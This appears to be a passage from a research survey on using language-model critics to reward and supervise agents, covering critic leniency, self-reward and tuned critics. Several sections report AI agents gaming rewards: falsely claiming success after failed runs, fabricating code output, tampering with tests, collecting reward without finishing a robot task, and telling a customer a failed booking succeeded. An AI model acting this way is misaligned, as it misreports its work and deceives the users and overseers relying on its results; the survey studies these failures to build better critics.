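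The lower figure came from runs where most errors were wrong acceptances, and the formula suggests why such errors would lower it. A lenient critic that accepts every success and half the failures has a J of 0.5, and so does a strict critic that accepts half the successes and no failures. When an agent succeeds 10% of the time, successes get an average lead of 1.0 from the lenient critic and 2.3 from the strict one. At a 90% success rate, the figures are reversed. Leniency therefore does the most harm on hard tasks, where agents have the most to learn.

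Other work also finds wrong acceptances more harmful than wrong rejections. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.4% over six benchmarks after training with correct rewards. Wrongly rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered this to 47.8%, and wrongly accepting 10% of incorrect ones lowered it to 46.8%. *OS-Themis* (2026), which builds critics for agents that use graphical interfaces, recommends giving up a little recall for better precision once recall is high enough.

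A developer who knows the error rates can correct for random errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the rates from a small labelled set and adjusts the training for them. On a set of programming problems, this raised one small model's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% and barely changed another's. The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on how it looks.

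### Errors the agent can learn to cause

That assumption probably doesn't hold for critics of agents, because Sun et al. and Advani both found that these critics' verdicts depend partly on what the agent writes, including its closing claims.

A small extension of the reward formula shows what an agent could gain from this. Let c be the share of failed runs that end with a confident claim of success. The critic accepts a failed run with probability a if it contains the claim and b if it doesn't. Then

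1 − TNR = b + c · (a − b).

Suppose the critic passes 90% of successful runs, 70% of failed runs that end with a claim of success, and 30% of failed runs that don't, and each pass earns a reward of 1. An agent that succeeds in 10% of its runs and claims success after half of its failures earns an average reward of 0.54. If it learns to claim success after every failure, its average reward rises to 0.72, though it still succeeds in only 10% of its runs. If it kept claiming success after only half of its failures, it would have to raise its success rate to 55% to earn the same reward.

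The change also makes the critic worse, although nobody has altered it. TNR falls from 50% to 30%, and J falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which halves the remaining reward for real success. A critic that looked adequate before training can therefore become nearly useless during it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a program that could check every answer. Then they altered the program so that it also accepted any output containing a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with correct rewards. It levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

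The two words led to different habits. With "Certainly", the model started with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. It stopped improving because almost every answer already earned the full reward. With "python", the model wrote code that nobody ran, made up the output and gave that as its answer. The rate of wrong acceptances was low at first, but the collapse still happened because training made the word more common.

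A confident closing sentence is like "Certainly" because an agent can add it and still work just as carefully. By this analogy, rewarding it would stall learning rather than reverse it. Stopping early and claiming to be finished is more like "python" because it replaces the work. Sun and colleagues found that two-thirds of critics' errors involved accepting runs that stopped short of the goal, so this habit would often earn a reward.

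In other cases, nobody planted the weakness in the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which stock opening phrases easily swayed the language model judging the answers. After training, 94% of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Filtering can also pass on such habits. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that fine-tuned six models on example solutions, only 1.2% of which involved tampering with the tests. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. If a lenient critic selects the training examples, bad runs could make up far more than 1.2% of them, though most would be ordinary failures rather than deliberate cheating.

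Direct evidence is scarce for agents that act in an environment. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of this kind in the literature up to September 2026. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), which their survey doesn't include, reports a similar experiment. An untuned vision-language model supplied the only reward for a simulated robot that had to assemble a nut. The model often judged the task complete before the robot had finished, and the robot learned to collect high rewards without ever completing it.

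### A frozen critic in a household game

*SEEA-R1* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared trained and untrained critics as sources of reward for a language-model agent. The agent, built on Qwen2.5 models with seven billion parameters, played the household game ALFWorld. At each turn, the system tried up to five candidate actions and played many of them out to see where they led. It then used a form of GRPO to train the agent to favour actions that had led to higher rewards. The critic read the history and answered "success", "failure" or "continue".

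The team used three sources of reward:

- **The game itself.** This gave the best results, as expected.
- **An untrained critic that stayed frozen.** The agent's success rate was high after the first round of training, then declined in later rounds.
- **A critic that the team trained alongside the agent.** The agent improved steadily and came close to the results with the game's own rewards.

Tian and colleagues suggest that the frozen critic's mistakes may have favoured useful actions by chance at first and misled the agent later. Performance would be expected to decline if the agent had learned to trigger wrong acceptances, but they do not report how the critic's TNR changed, so the cause remains uncertain. A critic with errors in both directions and a J near zero could also let performance drift downwards. A developer who ran only a short trial would have seen the early success and could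 have wrongly judged the frozen critic to be reliable.

In the text version of the game, the agent solved 85.1% of unseen tasks after training on the game's rewards and 80.3% after training on the trained critic's. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 75.4%, so the critic's rewards produced about half the gain that the game's did. In the version with images, the agent solved 36.2% with the game's rewards and 23.9% with the critic's.

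According to the paper's outline of the training loop, each round collects data that include the game's true rewards, then uses these data to update both the agent and the critic. If the critic learned from those rewards, as the outline suggests, the environment still supplied the supervision indirectly, although the paper describes the results with the critic as achieved "without environmental reward". The experiment would then show that a critic trained on true outcomes can replace them in the agent's reward, but not that a model can teach itself to judge without them.

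The evidence comes from a single benchmark, ALFWorld, with 134 unseen test games. The gap between 85.1% and 80.3% is about six games and could be due to chance. ALFWorld has short text commands and a limited set of household tasks, so the result may not carry over to websites or desktop software. The test also used a 7B model from 2024 or 2025, so it doesn't show how a current frontier model would behave as a frozen critic.

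### A model that grades its own arithmetic

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) measured how a critic's errors changed during training. Its main test used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3, 5 and 7 can reach 19 with (7 × 3) − 2. Qwen 2.5 7B attempted the puzzles, and a frozen copy of the same model judged its answers. The critic was shown only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it, to make manipulation harder. A program also checked the answers, but its verdicts did not affect the training.

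The researchers tried four prompts for the critic, from brief to very explicit. Early in training, TNR was close to its maximum with all four. With three of them it later fell sharply, because the solver found wrong answers that the critic accepted. The average self-reward then diverged from the program's reward, and the solver did poorly on test puzzles. With the most explicit prompt, the two rewards stayed close, and the model improved by about 20%, as much as it did when the program supplied the reward.

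A better prompt was therefore enough to prevent the problem in this setting. But all four prompts looked good at the start, so a test on recorded answers would not have identified the one that kept working. The researchers could tell because they had a program that checked answers for correctness. A developer who uses self-reward because no such program exists would see only the self-reward, which looks best when the model is exploiting it.

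Simonds and colleagues also trained the model on integration problems. When judging its own answers, the model accepted about 10% of the incorrect ones and rejected about 10% of the correct ones, which gives a J of about 0.8. It still improved, though its rate of wrong acceptances rose slowly. Some of the answers counted as wrongly accepted may have been correct but unreadable to the checking program, since the model often used the wrong format.

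In a further test, the model also wrote its own practice problems. Its score on a qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition, rose eight points to 43% and then levelled off. The researchers attribute the plateau to the frozen critic's limits.

When GPT-4o, a stronger critic, judged another 7B model, its verdicts depended less on the wording of the prompt and were harder for the solver to manipulate. The 7B model's score rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o itself scored only 42% on the exam. Checking an integral is easier than finding it, because one can differentiate the answer and compare the result with the original function. There may be no such shortcut for checking an agent's run, particularly when the record lacks the decisive evidence.

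### Rewarding confidence and agreement

Some self-reward methods skip the verdict and reward the model for being confident or consistent. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to choose the better of two answers, using labels based on the model's own current and earlier choices. It also gave a small bonus to explanations that resembled the model's other explanations of the same choice. In one test, the bonus instead rewarded high token confidence, meaning that the model assigned high probabilities to the words it wrote.

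When a reward for confidence replaced the original bonus for explanations, the model's average score on two benchmarks fell from 68.2 to 65.4. The whole fall was on JudgeBench, where accuracy dropped from 56.1% to 50.3%. Liang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, with the model becoming confident in wrong words. But the model averaged 66.7 without any bonus for explanations, so more than half of the fall came from losing the original bonus. Rewarding confidence accounts for at most 1.3 points, which could be ordinary variation between training runs. The test also covered preferences between answers rather than task completion.

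Gupta and Joshi describe clearer failures in methods that reward answers matching the model's own majority vote. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Majority voting can still help on small sets of problems. It raised one mathematics model's score on a competition exam from 12.9% to 40.2%.

Updating the evaluator along with the agent doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In one study of rewards based on the model's certainty, the model exploited a frozen scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer updated with the model lasted for all 150. But in other work with longer runs, certainty rewards from scorers updated with the model also collapsed.

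### Retries and live supervision

A weak critic also limits an agent whose weights never change. The table shows the results when Andrade and colleagues used an ordinary critic, without their improved prompting method, to give agents feedback and send them back to the task.

| Agent and tasks | Success without critic | Success with ordinary critic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, VisualWebArena | 45% | 46% |
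| UI-TARS-1.5, OSWorld | 22% | 24% |
| Robot controller, hanging a tool | 24% | 16% |

On VisualWebArena, the critic increased token use by half for a gain of one point. Its leniency explains much of this. Out of 100 tasks, the agent failed 55 on its own, and a critic with a true negative rate of 47% would accept about 29 of those failures and end the run. This agrees with the paper's finding that the critic endorsed flawed behaviour in 30% of tasks.

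But the critic would also have caught about 26 failures, and the net gain was still only one task. Most of those runs must still have failed, or wrong rejections must have made some successful runs fail. Better detection is therefore not enough if the feedback is poor or the agent cannot act on it.

The robot had to insert a hook into a base and then hang a wrench on the hook. With the critic, the robot completed at least the first part in 78% of attempts, up from 68%. But it completed both parts less often, apparently because the critic rarely triggered a new plan once the robot had made some progress.

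By contrast, oracle feedback added up to 21 points on VisualWebArena in the experiment with repeated attempts. Part of the oracle's advantage may come simply from keeping every success and retrying every failure. If an agent fails 55 of 100 tasks and each new attempt has a 15% chance of success, three more attempts would add about 21 successes, even if the agent learned nothing from its reflections. An ordinary critic leaves about half of the failures alone and sends some successes back for another attempt.

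### Where self-judging has worked

The best evidence in favour of self-reward comes from written answers. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on medical and scientific questions, with a frozen copy of the model as its critic. Each question came with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the critic decided whether the answer met each criterion. The method then divided the reward among the answer's words according to how strongly each had influenced the critic's decision.

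The table shows the average score over four benchmarks after training with different critics.

| Critic during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 34.3 |
| Frozen copy of the same 1.5B model | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 45.3 |

Replacing the model's own judgments with those of a model 20 times its size added less than one point. A stronger outside model graded the final answers, and the main results held up with a second grader from another company, so the gains did not come only from lenient scoring by the critic. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also argues that rubric-based training can work despite errors in the rewards. But it compares cheap critics with a stronger model, whose verdicts may also be wrong, and does not examine how different kinds of error affect the outcome.

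This setting is easier than judging an agent, partly because the rubric already lists what a good answer must contain. The critic answers many narrow questions instead of deciding what success requires. Small and large critics performed similarly, which suggests that much of their performance came from the rubric. The written answer is also the complete product, whereas an agent's record may omit the file, order or setting that determines whether the agent succeeded.

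The final grades are also weaker evidence than an environment check, because both graders were language models working from rubrics and could share some of the training critic's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical experiment in which a weak critic also used rubrics. The share of newly credited criteria that the model had not actually met rose from 39% to 65% during training. Zhang and colleagues propose extending their method to long agent tasks, where a critic would also have to determine whether the agent's actions had taken effect.

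## What prompting and tuning repair

With a rubric, the critic doesn't have to work out what success requires while it judges. Other remedies rewrite the critic's prompt, retrain its weights or change how the agent responds to the verdict, and each also tests an explanation of why untuned critics fail. If a new prompt makes a critic better at telling failed runs from successful ones, the model already had the ability but wasn't using it under the old prompt. If only training helps, the model probably lacked the ability, although an untried prompt might have worked.

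Prompting or tuning can also make the critic stricter without improving its judgment. For example, the bug-hunting prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for both good and bad patches.

### Describing success before judging

Gemini 2.5 Flash caught far more failed runs when it described how people usually carry out a task before it saw what the agent had done. Andrade and colleagues call this method *self-grounded verification*. It uses the same model twice:

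1. The model receives the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good run would involve. It has none of the agent's actions at this point.
2. The model receives the task, the full trajectory and its own description, and gives a verdict in the usual way.

In symbols, with ~ meaning "sampled from",

k ~ P(k | q, s₀, C)

y ~ P(y | q, τ, C, k), and r = h(y),

where k is the description, s₀ the opening screenshot, and the other letters stand for the task, trajectory, prompt, text and reward as before. The trajectory τ does not appear in the first line, so the model cannot bend its standard to fit what the agent did.

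The table gives results for six of the 14 critics, in percent, averaged over web and desktop runs.

| Critic | Usual prompt: TPR / TNR | Description first: TPR / TNR | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96 / 34 | 90 / 51 | +5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96 / 40 | 92 / 65 | +10.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92 / 44 | 89 / 54 | +3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 / 55 | 88 / 76 | +7.5 |
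| o4-mini | 88 / 71 | 86 / 82 | +4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 86 / 78 | 85 / 87 | +4 |

Balanced accuracy rose for all 14 critics, so the method did more than make them stricter. GPT-4.1 Mini gained the most. Its plain accuracy rose from 60% to 74%, and it became about as good a critic as the larger GPT-4.1 is with the usual prompt. The method required no new weights or labelled runs, which is good evidence that part of the leniency comes from how the models go about judging.

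The weaker models still accepted about half of the failed runs. Flash-Lite's descriptions of success helped the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Flash-Lite probably had more trouble checking a run against a description than knowing what success looks like.

Better verdicts also helped the agents. When the critic reviewed the work and sent unfinished runs back, the success rate on VisualWebArena rose from 45% without a critic to 54%. With the ordinary critic, it was 46%. The success rate rose from 22% to 27% on OSWorld and from 24% to 32% on the robot's tool-hanging task. In the experiment with repeated attempts and reflection, the method produced a gain of up to 10 points, about half the gain from the oracle. The web agent used 2.2 times as many tokens with the critic as without one.

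Some of the successes that the improved critic rejects are lucky, such as when the agent buys the cheapest product without comparing prices. These rejections rarely made the agent fail, because it usually went back, checked and still finished the task. On VisualWebArena, the critic wrongly rejected the work in 7.4% of tasks, but only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure as a result. Another 10% of tasks improved because the critic caught a real failure.

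### Putting known outcomes into the prompt

Self-grounded verification needs no information about past results. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) also kept the critic's weights frozen but used labelled runs to improve its rubric. They used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and critic on tau-bench's customer service tasks.

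The search starts from an ordinary hand-written rubric. The critic applies it to runs with known outcomes. A language model then receives the rubric, the runs the critic misjudged and their true outcomes, and writes a new version. A version stays in the pool if it does at least as well as the best one so far on a separate set of 26 labelled runs. After about 200 verdicts, the team stops the search, and the critic uses the best rubric to judge new runs without access to the environment.

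On 62 test runs, the critic accepted nine of the 52 failures with the original rubric and six with the new one. This is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many, and a difference of three runs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). The critic accepted only two of the ten successes with either rubric. Its balanced accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

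The individual cases are more encouraging than the totals. In one, the booking tool returned the message "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The original critic accepted the agent's claim. The new rubric had the critic check whether the tools had run without errors and whether the agent had fulfilled the request, and the critic failed the run. The error message was already in the record, and the model could use it once the prompt directed it there.

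Labelled runs do not necessarily help. When the team added four to the prompt as examples and left the rubric unchanged, the critic accepted 17 of the 52 failures.

The method still needs an oracle because the rubric writer uses the true outcomes to find which verdicts to fix. If the critic's own verdicts replaced the true outcomes, the starting rubric would already match them perfectly, and the search would have nothing to improve. But the oracle is needed only for the 111 runs used in the search, and a developer can then judge any number of new runs without it.

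In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared two self-assessment prompts for agents shopping in WebShop, a simulated online store. With both prompts, the agents estimated their progress before each action. The second prompt also included completed runs that the same model had annotated with progress estimates after learning how they ended.

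| Prompt | DeepSeek: success rate | GPT-5.1: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No progress estimates | 57.4% | 42.8% |
| Agent estimates its progress | 53.5% | 36.3% |
| Same, with examples annotated in hindsight | 59.6% | 47.3% |
| Same, with made-up annotations | 57.8% | 45.3% |

Asking for a progress estimate made both agents worse. In one run, the agent treated a colour as selected when it was only available, and estimated its progress at 80%. With the hindsight examples, it described the colour correctly and estimated 45%. The last row shows that example runs help a little even when their annotations are nonsense, so the annotations account for only about two points. Among small models, hindsight examples raised the success rate of a 7B Qwen model from 14% to 24% but lowered that of a 3B model from 12.5% to 10.6%.

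### Training on verdicts that strong critics agree on

The weakest critics remained far behind even with prompting, and training has helped them more. Sun and colleagues measured the leniency of 27 critics in *OSReward*, then trained two open critics called OS-Shepherd, with 9 and 35 billion parameters.

Human labeling would have been far too slow, so the team had strong untuned models judge a large collection of runs, varying the model and the number of screenshots. It kept the roughly 85% of runs for which the verdicts were nearly unanimous and the strongest models did not dissent. This produced about 96,600 training examples, each with a verdict and the written reasoning of a critic that reached it.

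The team first fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models to reproduce the reasoning and verdicts. These critics still accepted some false successes, but they often judged the same runs correctly when asked several times. The team then collected such runs and used GRPO to reward the correct verdict.

The table compares the trained critics with the models they started from, on the human-labelled runs. All figures are percentages.

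| Critic | All runs: TPR / TNR | Balanced accuracy | Hard set: TPR / TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untuned | 98.9 / 59.9 | 79.4 | 97.7 / 14.1 | 55.9 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6 / 86.0 | 86.3 | 66.3 / 57.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untuned | 92.4 / 74.5 | 83.5 | 83.7 / 36.9 | 60.3 |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0 / 86.2 | 85.6 | 68.6 / 60.1 | 64.3 |

Training almost eliminated the leniency on ordinary runs, but much of the change came from a stricter cut-off for judging a run successful. On the hard set, the share of failures the 9B critic caught rose by 43 percentage points, while the share of successes it recognised fell by 31 points, so its balanced accuracy rose by six points. The 35B model gained only two points on the full set.

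The stricter cut-off is valuable in itself when a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection, as in training on hard tasks. It also carried over to runs from OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, which were not in the training data. On all three, OS-Shepherd was more accurate than every general open model in the comparison, including one about 44 times the size of the 9B critic. Sun and colleagues describe the effect on these benchmarks as a shift towards catching failures at roughly constant balanced accuracy. The 51,200 verdicts cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B and would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

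The second stage gives some evidence about the cause of the leniency, because the model could already judge those false successes correctly some of the time and training made that ability more dependable. The first stage is harder to interpret because it also passed on reasoning from much stronger models.

The source of the labels also limits what the critics can learn. If all the strong models accept the same failed run, it enters the training data as a success. Strong critics do tend to fail on the same runs, and requiring them to agree does not catch these shared errors. The filter also discards the runs they disagree on, which may be the most instructive. This could be why the two trained critics ended up so close together even though the 35B model started well ahead, but the study does not test this.

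### A critic that could not use the full record

In other cases an untuned model lacks a basic skill. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted a critic that could read every screenshot of a run, because the last one is often not enough to confirm details such as the date of a flight. They compared the precision of several critics on AgentRewardBench and OSWorld, first giving them only the last screenshot and then all the screenshots.

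| Critic | AgentRewardBench: last / all | OSWorld: last / all |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% / 72% | 46% / 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65% / 26% | 42% / 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64% / 25% | 37% / 20% |
| World State Model (tuned 7B) | – / 72% | – / 74% |

More evidence helped GPT-4o but lowered the untuned Qwen critics' precision to 25%. About a quarter of the runs in AgentRewardBench succeed, so the Qwen critics' acceptances carried almost no information. The team suspects that the Qwen models had too little training on long series of large screenshots, which nearly fill their 32,000-token context. Showing them less avoids the problem but also removes evidence, so changing the prompt alone probably could not have repaired them.

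A small amount of fine-tuning turned Qwen2.5-VL-7B into the World State Model, which came close to GPT-4o on both benchmarks, including on software it had not been trained to judge. To build the training data, the team had GPT-4o judge runs on 43 tasks in the Chrome browser and kept only the 860 judgments that matched the benchmark's scripts. They added 1,000 pairs of screenshots from before and after an action, with descriptions of what had changed. As with the trained critic in SEEA-R1, the training data relied on true outcomes, which the team used here to remove GPT-4o's mistakes.

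The team then used critics to train an agent, UI-TARS-7B, to operate the code editor VS Code. The agent started with a success rate of 13.0% on the benchmark's tasks.

| Source of reward | Imitating approved actions | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| World State Model (tuned 7B) | 23.2% | 34.8% |

This is some of the most direct evidence that tuning a critic can improve an agent. With the tuned critic, the agent's success rate rose from 13.0% to 34.8%, or 15 more successes in 69 attempts. The agent learned nothing useful from an untuned critic ten times larger. Its success rate fell to 11.6%, a difference of one attempt.

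The comparison may overstate the benefit of tuning, though. If the 72B critic also had to read every screenshot, it was tested in the condition where it did worst. A fairer baseline would be the same critic with only the last screenshot, or GPT-4o. The agent and critic also came from different models, so the experiment tests a tuned critic rather than self-reward.

### Confidence trained on the final outcome

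In October 2026, Hathidara trained an agent to predict its own success. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, played the household game ALFWorld and wrote an estimate from 0 to 100 with every action. It attempted each task six times, and the final outcome Y of an attempt (1 or 0) became the label for all its steps. A step with stated confidence c earned the reward

1 − (c − Y)²,

which is 1 minus the squared error in the Brier score. GRPO then favoured steps from successful attempts and steps with accurate estimates.

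The calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward variant. This did not lower the agent's success rate, which stayed at about 20%.

Most of that improvement came from learning to give lower estimates, which fell from an average of 48% to between 8% and 16%. Failed attempts last longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to an attempt that succeeded. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943, or about 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, at best slightly better than that constant estimate.

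They also became somewhat better at telling successful attempts from failed ones. The AUROC for the first three steps of an attempt rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent given the same training without a reward for accurate confidence. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56–66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%.

Hathidara traced this gain to differences between tasks, as the trained agent identified sooner which tasks it would fail. Training brought no detectable improvement in separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, where the AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it.

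Telling apart two attempts at the same task is harder than judging the task's difficulty, partly because the critic has less evidence at first. The task description already indicates difficulty, but both attempts begin with identical text, so at the first step they can differ only in the action the agent has just chosen. Most of the evidence for comparing them appears later.

The reward also gives the agent little incentive to learn the distinction. If all six attempts at a task fail, a low estimate is right for each one, so training lowers the estimate for the whole task. On a task the agent solves 5% of the time, always stating 5% gives an average squared error of only about 0.05, so identifying the rare success in advance could add almost nothing to the reward.

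The negative result is inconclusive, because only 15 to 20 test tasks had both successful and failed attempts. In TextWorld, another text game, training did improve the comparison between attempts at the same task. AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over whole runs. The trained confidence is therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person than for picking the best of several attempts.

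### Good results on one robot

A tuned critic can seem excellent in one setting but do worse in another. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a 27B model on about 52,600 records of robot attempts, some with labels from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The original model could already make yes-or-no decisions about images but had not been trained specifically on robots. In the tests, the original and tuned models received the same images, while GPT-6 Astra received fewer. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent.

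| Test runs | RoboJev-27B | Starting model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 runs with the SO-101 robot arm | 95.2 | 88.1 | 93.3 |
| 80 of these, on two tasks absent from robot training | 92.5 | 91.3 | 96.3 |
| 459 runs from other labs and set-ups | 78.2 | 79.4 | 77.8 |

The headline figure of 95.2% comes from a robot and lab set-up that also appear in the training data. On the two new tasks, RoboJev beat its starting model by only one run out of 80, and GPT-6 Astra beat both. In other labs, the training did not help, and RoboJev's probabilities became less trustworthy, with an ECE of 0.15 instead of 0.03.

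Smaller 4B versions show the trade-off more clearly. Chen varied how much of the weight change from training was applied to them. With a quarter of the change, balanced accuracy was 84.0% on the SO-101 runs and 72.6% in the other labs. Applying the full change raised accuracy on the SO-101 runs to 89.1% but lowered it in the other labs to 61.4%. FailBench found the same kind of loss in all five of its fine-tuned robot critics, which had lower average scores than their original models.

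A penalty during training can limit the damage from tuning. For some of the data, Chen penalised RoboJev for departing from the starting model's predictions. In the other labs, the starting model's AUROC was 0.90. After tuning, it was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.85 without it, although each of these two figures comes from a single training run.

### Predicting failure without preventing it

Even a critic that predicts failure accurately may make an agent worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (February 2026) fine-tuned the very small Qwen3-0.6B on steps from agent runs, labelled by whether the run had succeeded. The resulting critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen.

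The team then used the critic to intervene in live runs. When the critic's estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's context, up to three times in a 15-step run. The table shows success rates in percent, with the range over four versions of the method.

| Agent | HotPotQA: alone / with critic | GAIA: alone / with critic | ALFWorld: alone / with critic |
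|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57 / 50–55 | 19 / 9–15 | 6 / 7–9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70 / 67–70 | 34 / 23–31 | 15 / 13–16 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64 / 35–39 | 47 / 12–17 | 16 / 15–17 |

MiniMax lost at least 25 percentage points on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several searches. No version of the method helped any agent on HotPotQA or on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. The only clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, where it nearly always failed on its own.

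A simple formula explains the pattern. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention should help only an agent that fails more than 82% of the time. Qwen failed 89% of the pilot tasks, and intervention did help. The same rates would predict a gain of about eight points on the full set, far more than the 2.8 the team measured, so a small pilot may get the direction right and the size wrong.

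A critic with a high AUROC can still have a high d, because it judges a run at every step and false alarms accumulate. If each step of a good run had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, more than half of good 15-step runs would be interrupted at least once. A perfect predictor would never disturb a good run, but its benefit would still be only p · r. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that limit at four to eight percentage points. It is this low because the agents often failed to use a correction.

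They conclude that the agent's response matters more than the critic's accuracy. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because the critic was also least accurate on MiniMax, the agent it harmed most, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.98 for Qwen.

The timing of a correction may also matter. In the VisualWebArena experiment with self-grounded verification, the critic intervened only after the agent declared itself finished. The published figures imply that it turned about 18% of failures into successes and about 2% of successes into failures. At those rates, such a critic would help any agent that fails more than about 9% of its tasks.

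### How much depends on being untuned

A critic can be reliable without tuning. Claude Opus 4.8, an untuned critic, did much better than both OS-Shepherd models on the human-labelled runs, including the hard set. Prompting can also make untuned models less lenient. A description written in advance reduced leniency in all 14 models that Andrade and colleagues tested.

The narrower claim that small, inexpensive untuned models are poor critics of long runs is better supported. Training can bring them close to much larger models if the training labels reflect true outcomes and the training records resemble those the critic will judge. The benefit can vanish when the robot or laboratory changes, and detecting this requires labelled runs from the new setting. Tuning therefore reduces the number of runs an oracle must check, but the oracle is still needed. Even OS-Shepherd, which learned from other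 models' verdicts, needed 1,019 human-labelled runs to determine which of those models were trustworthy.
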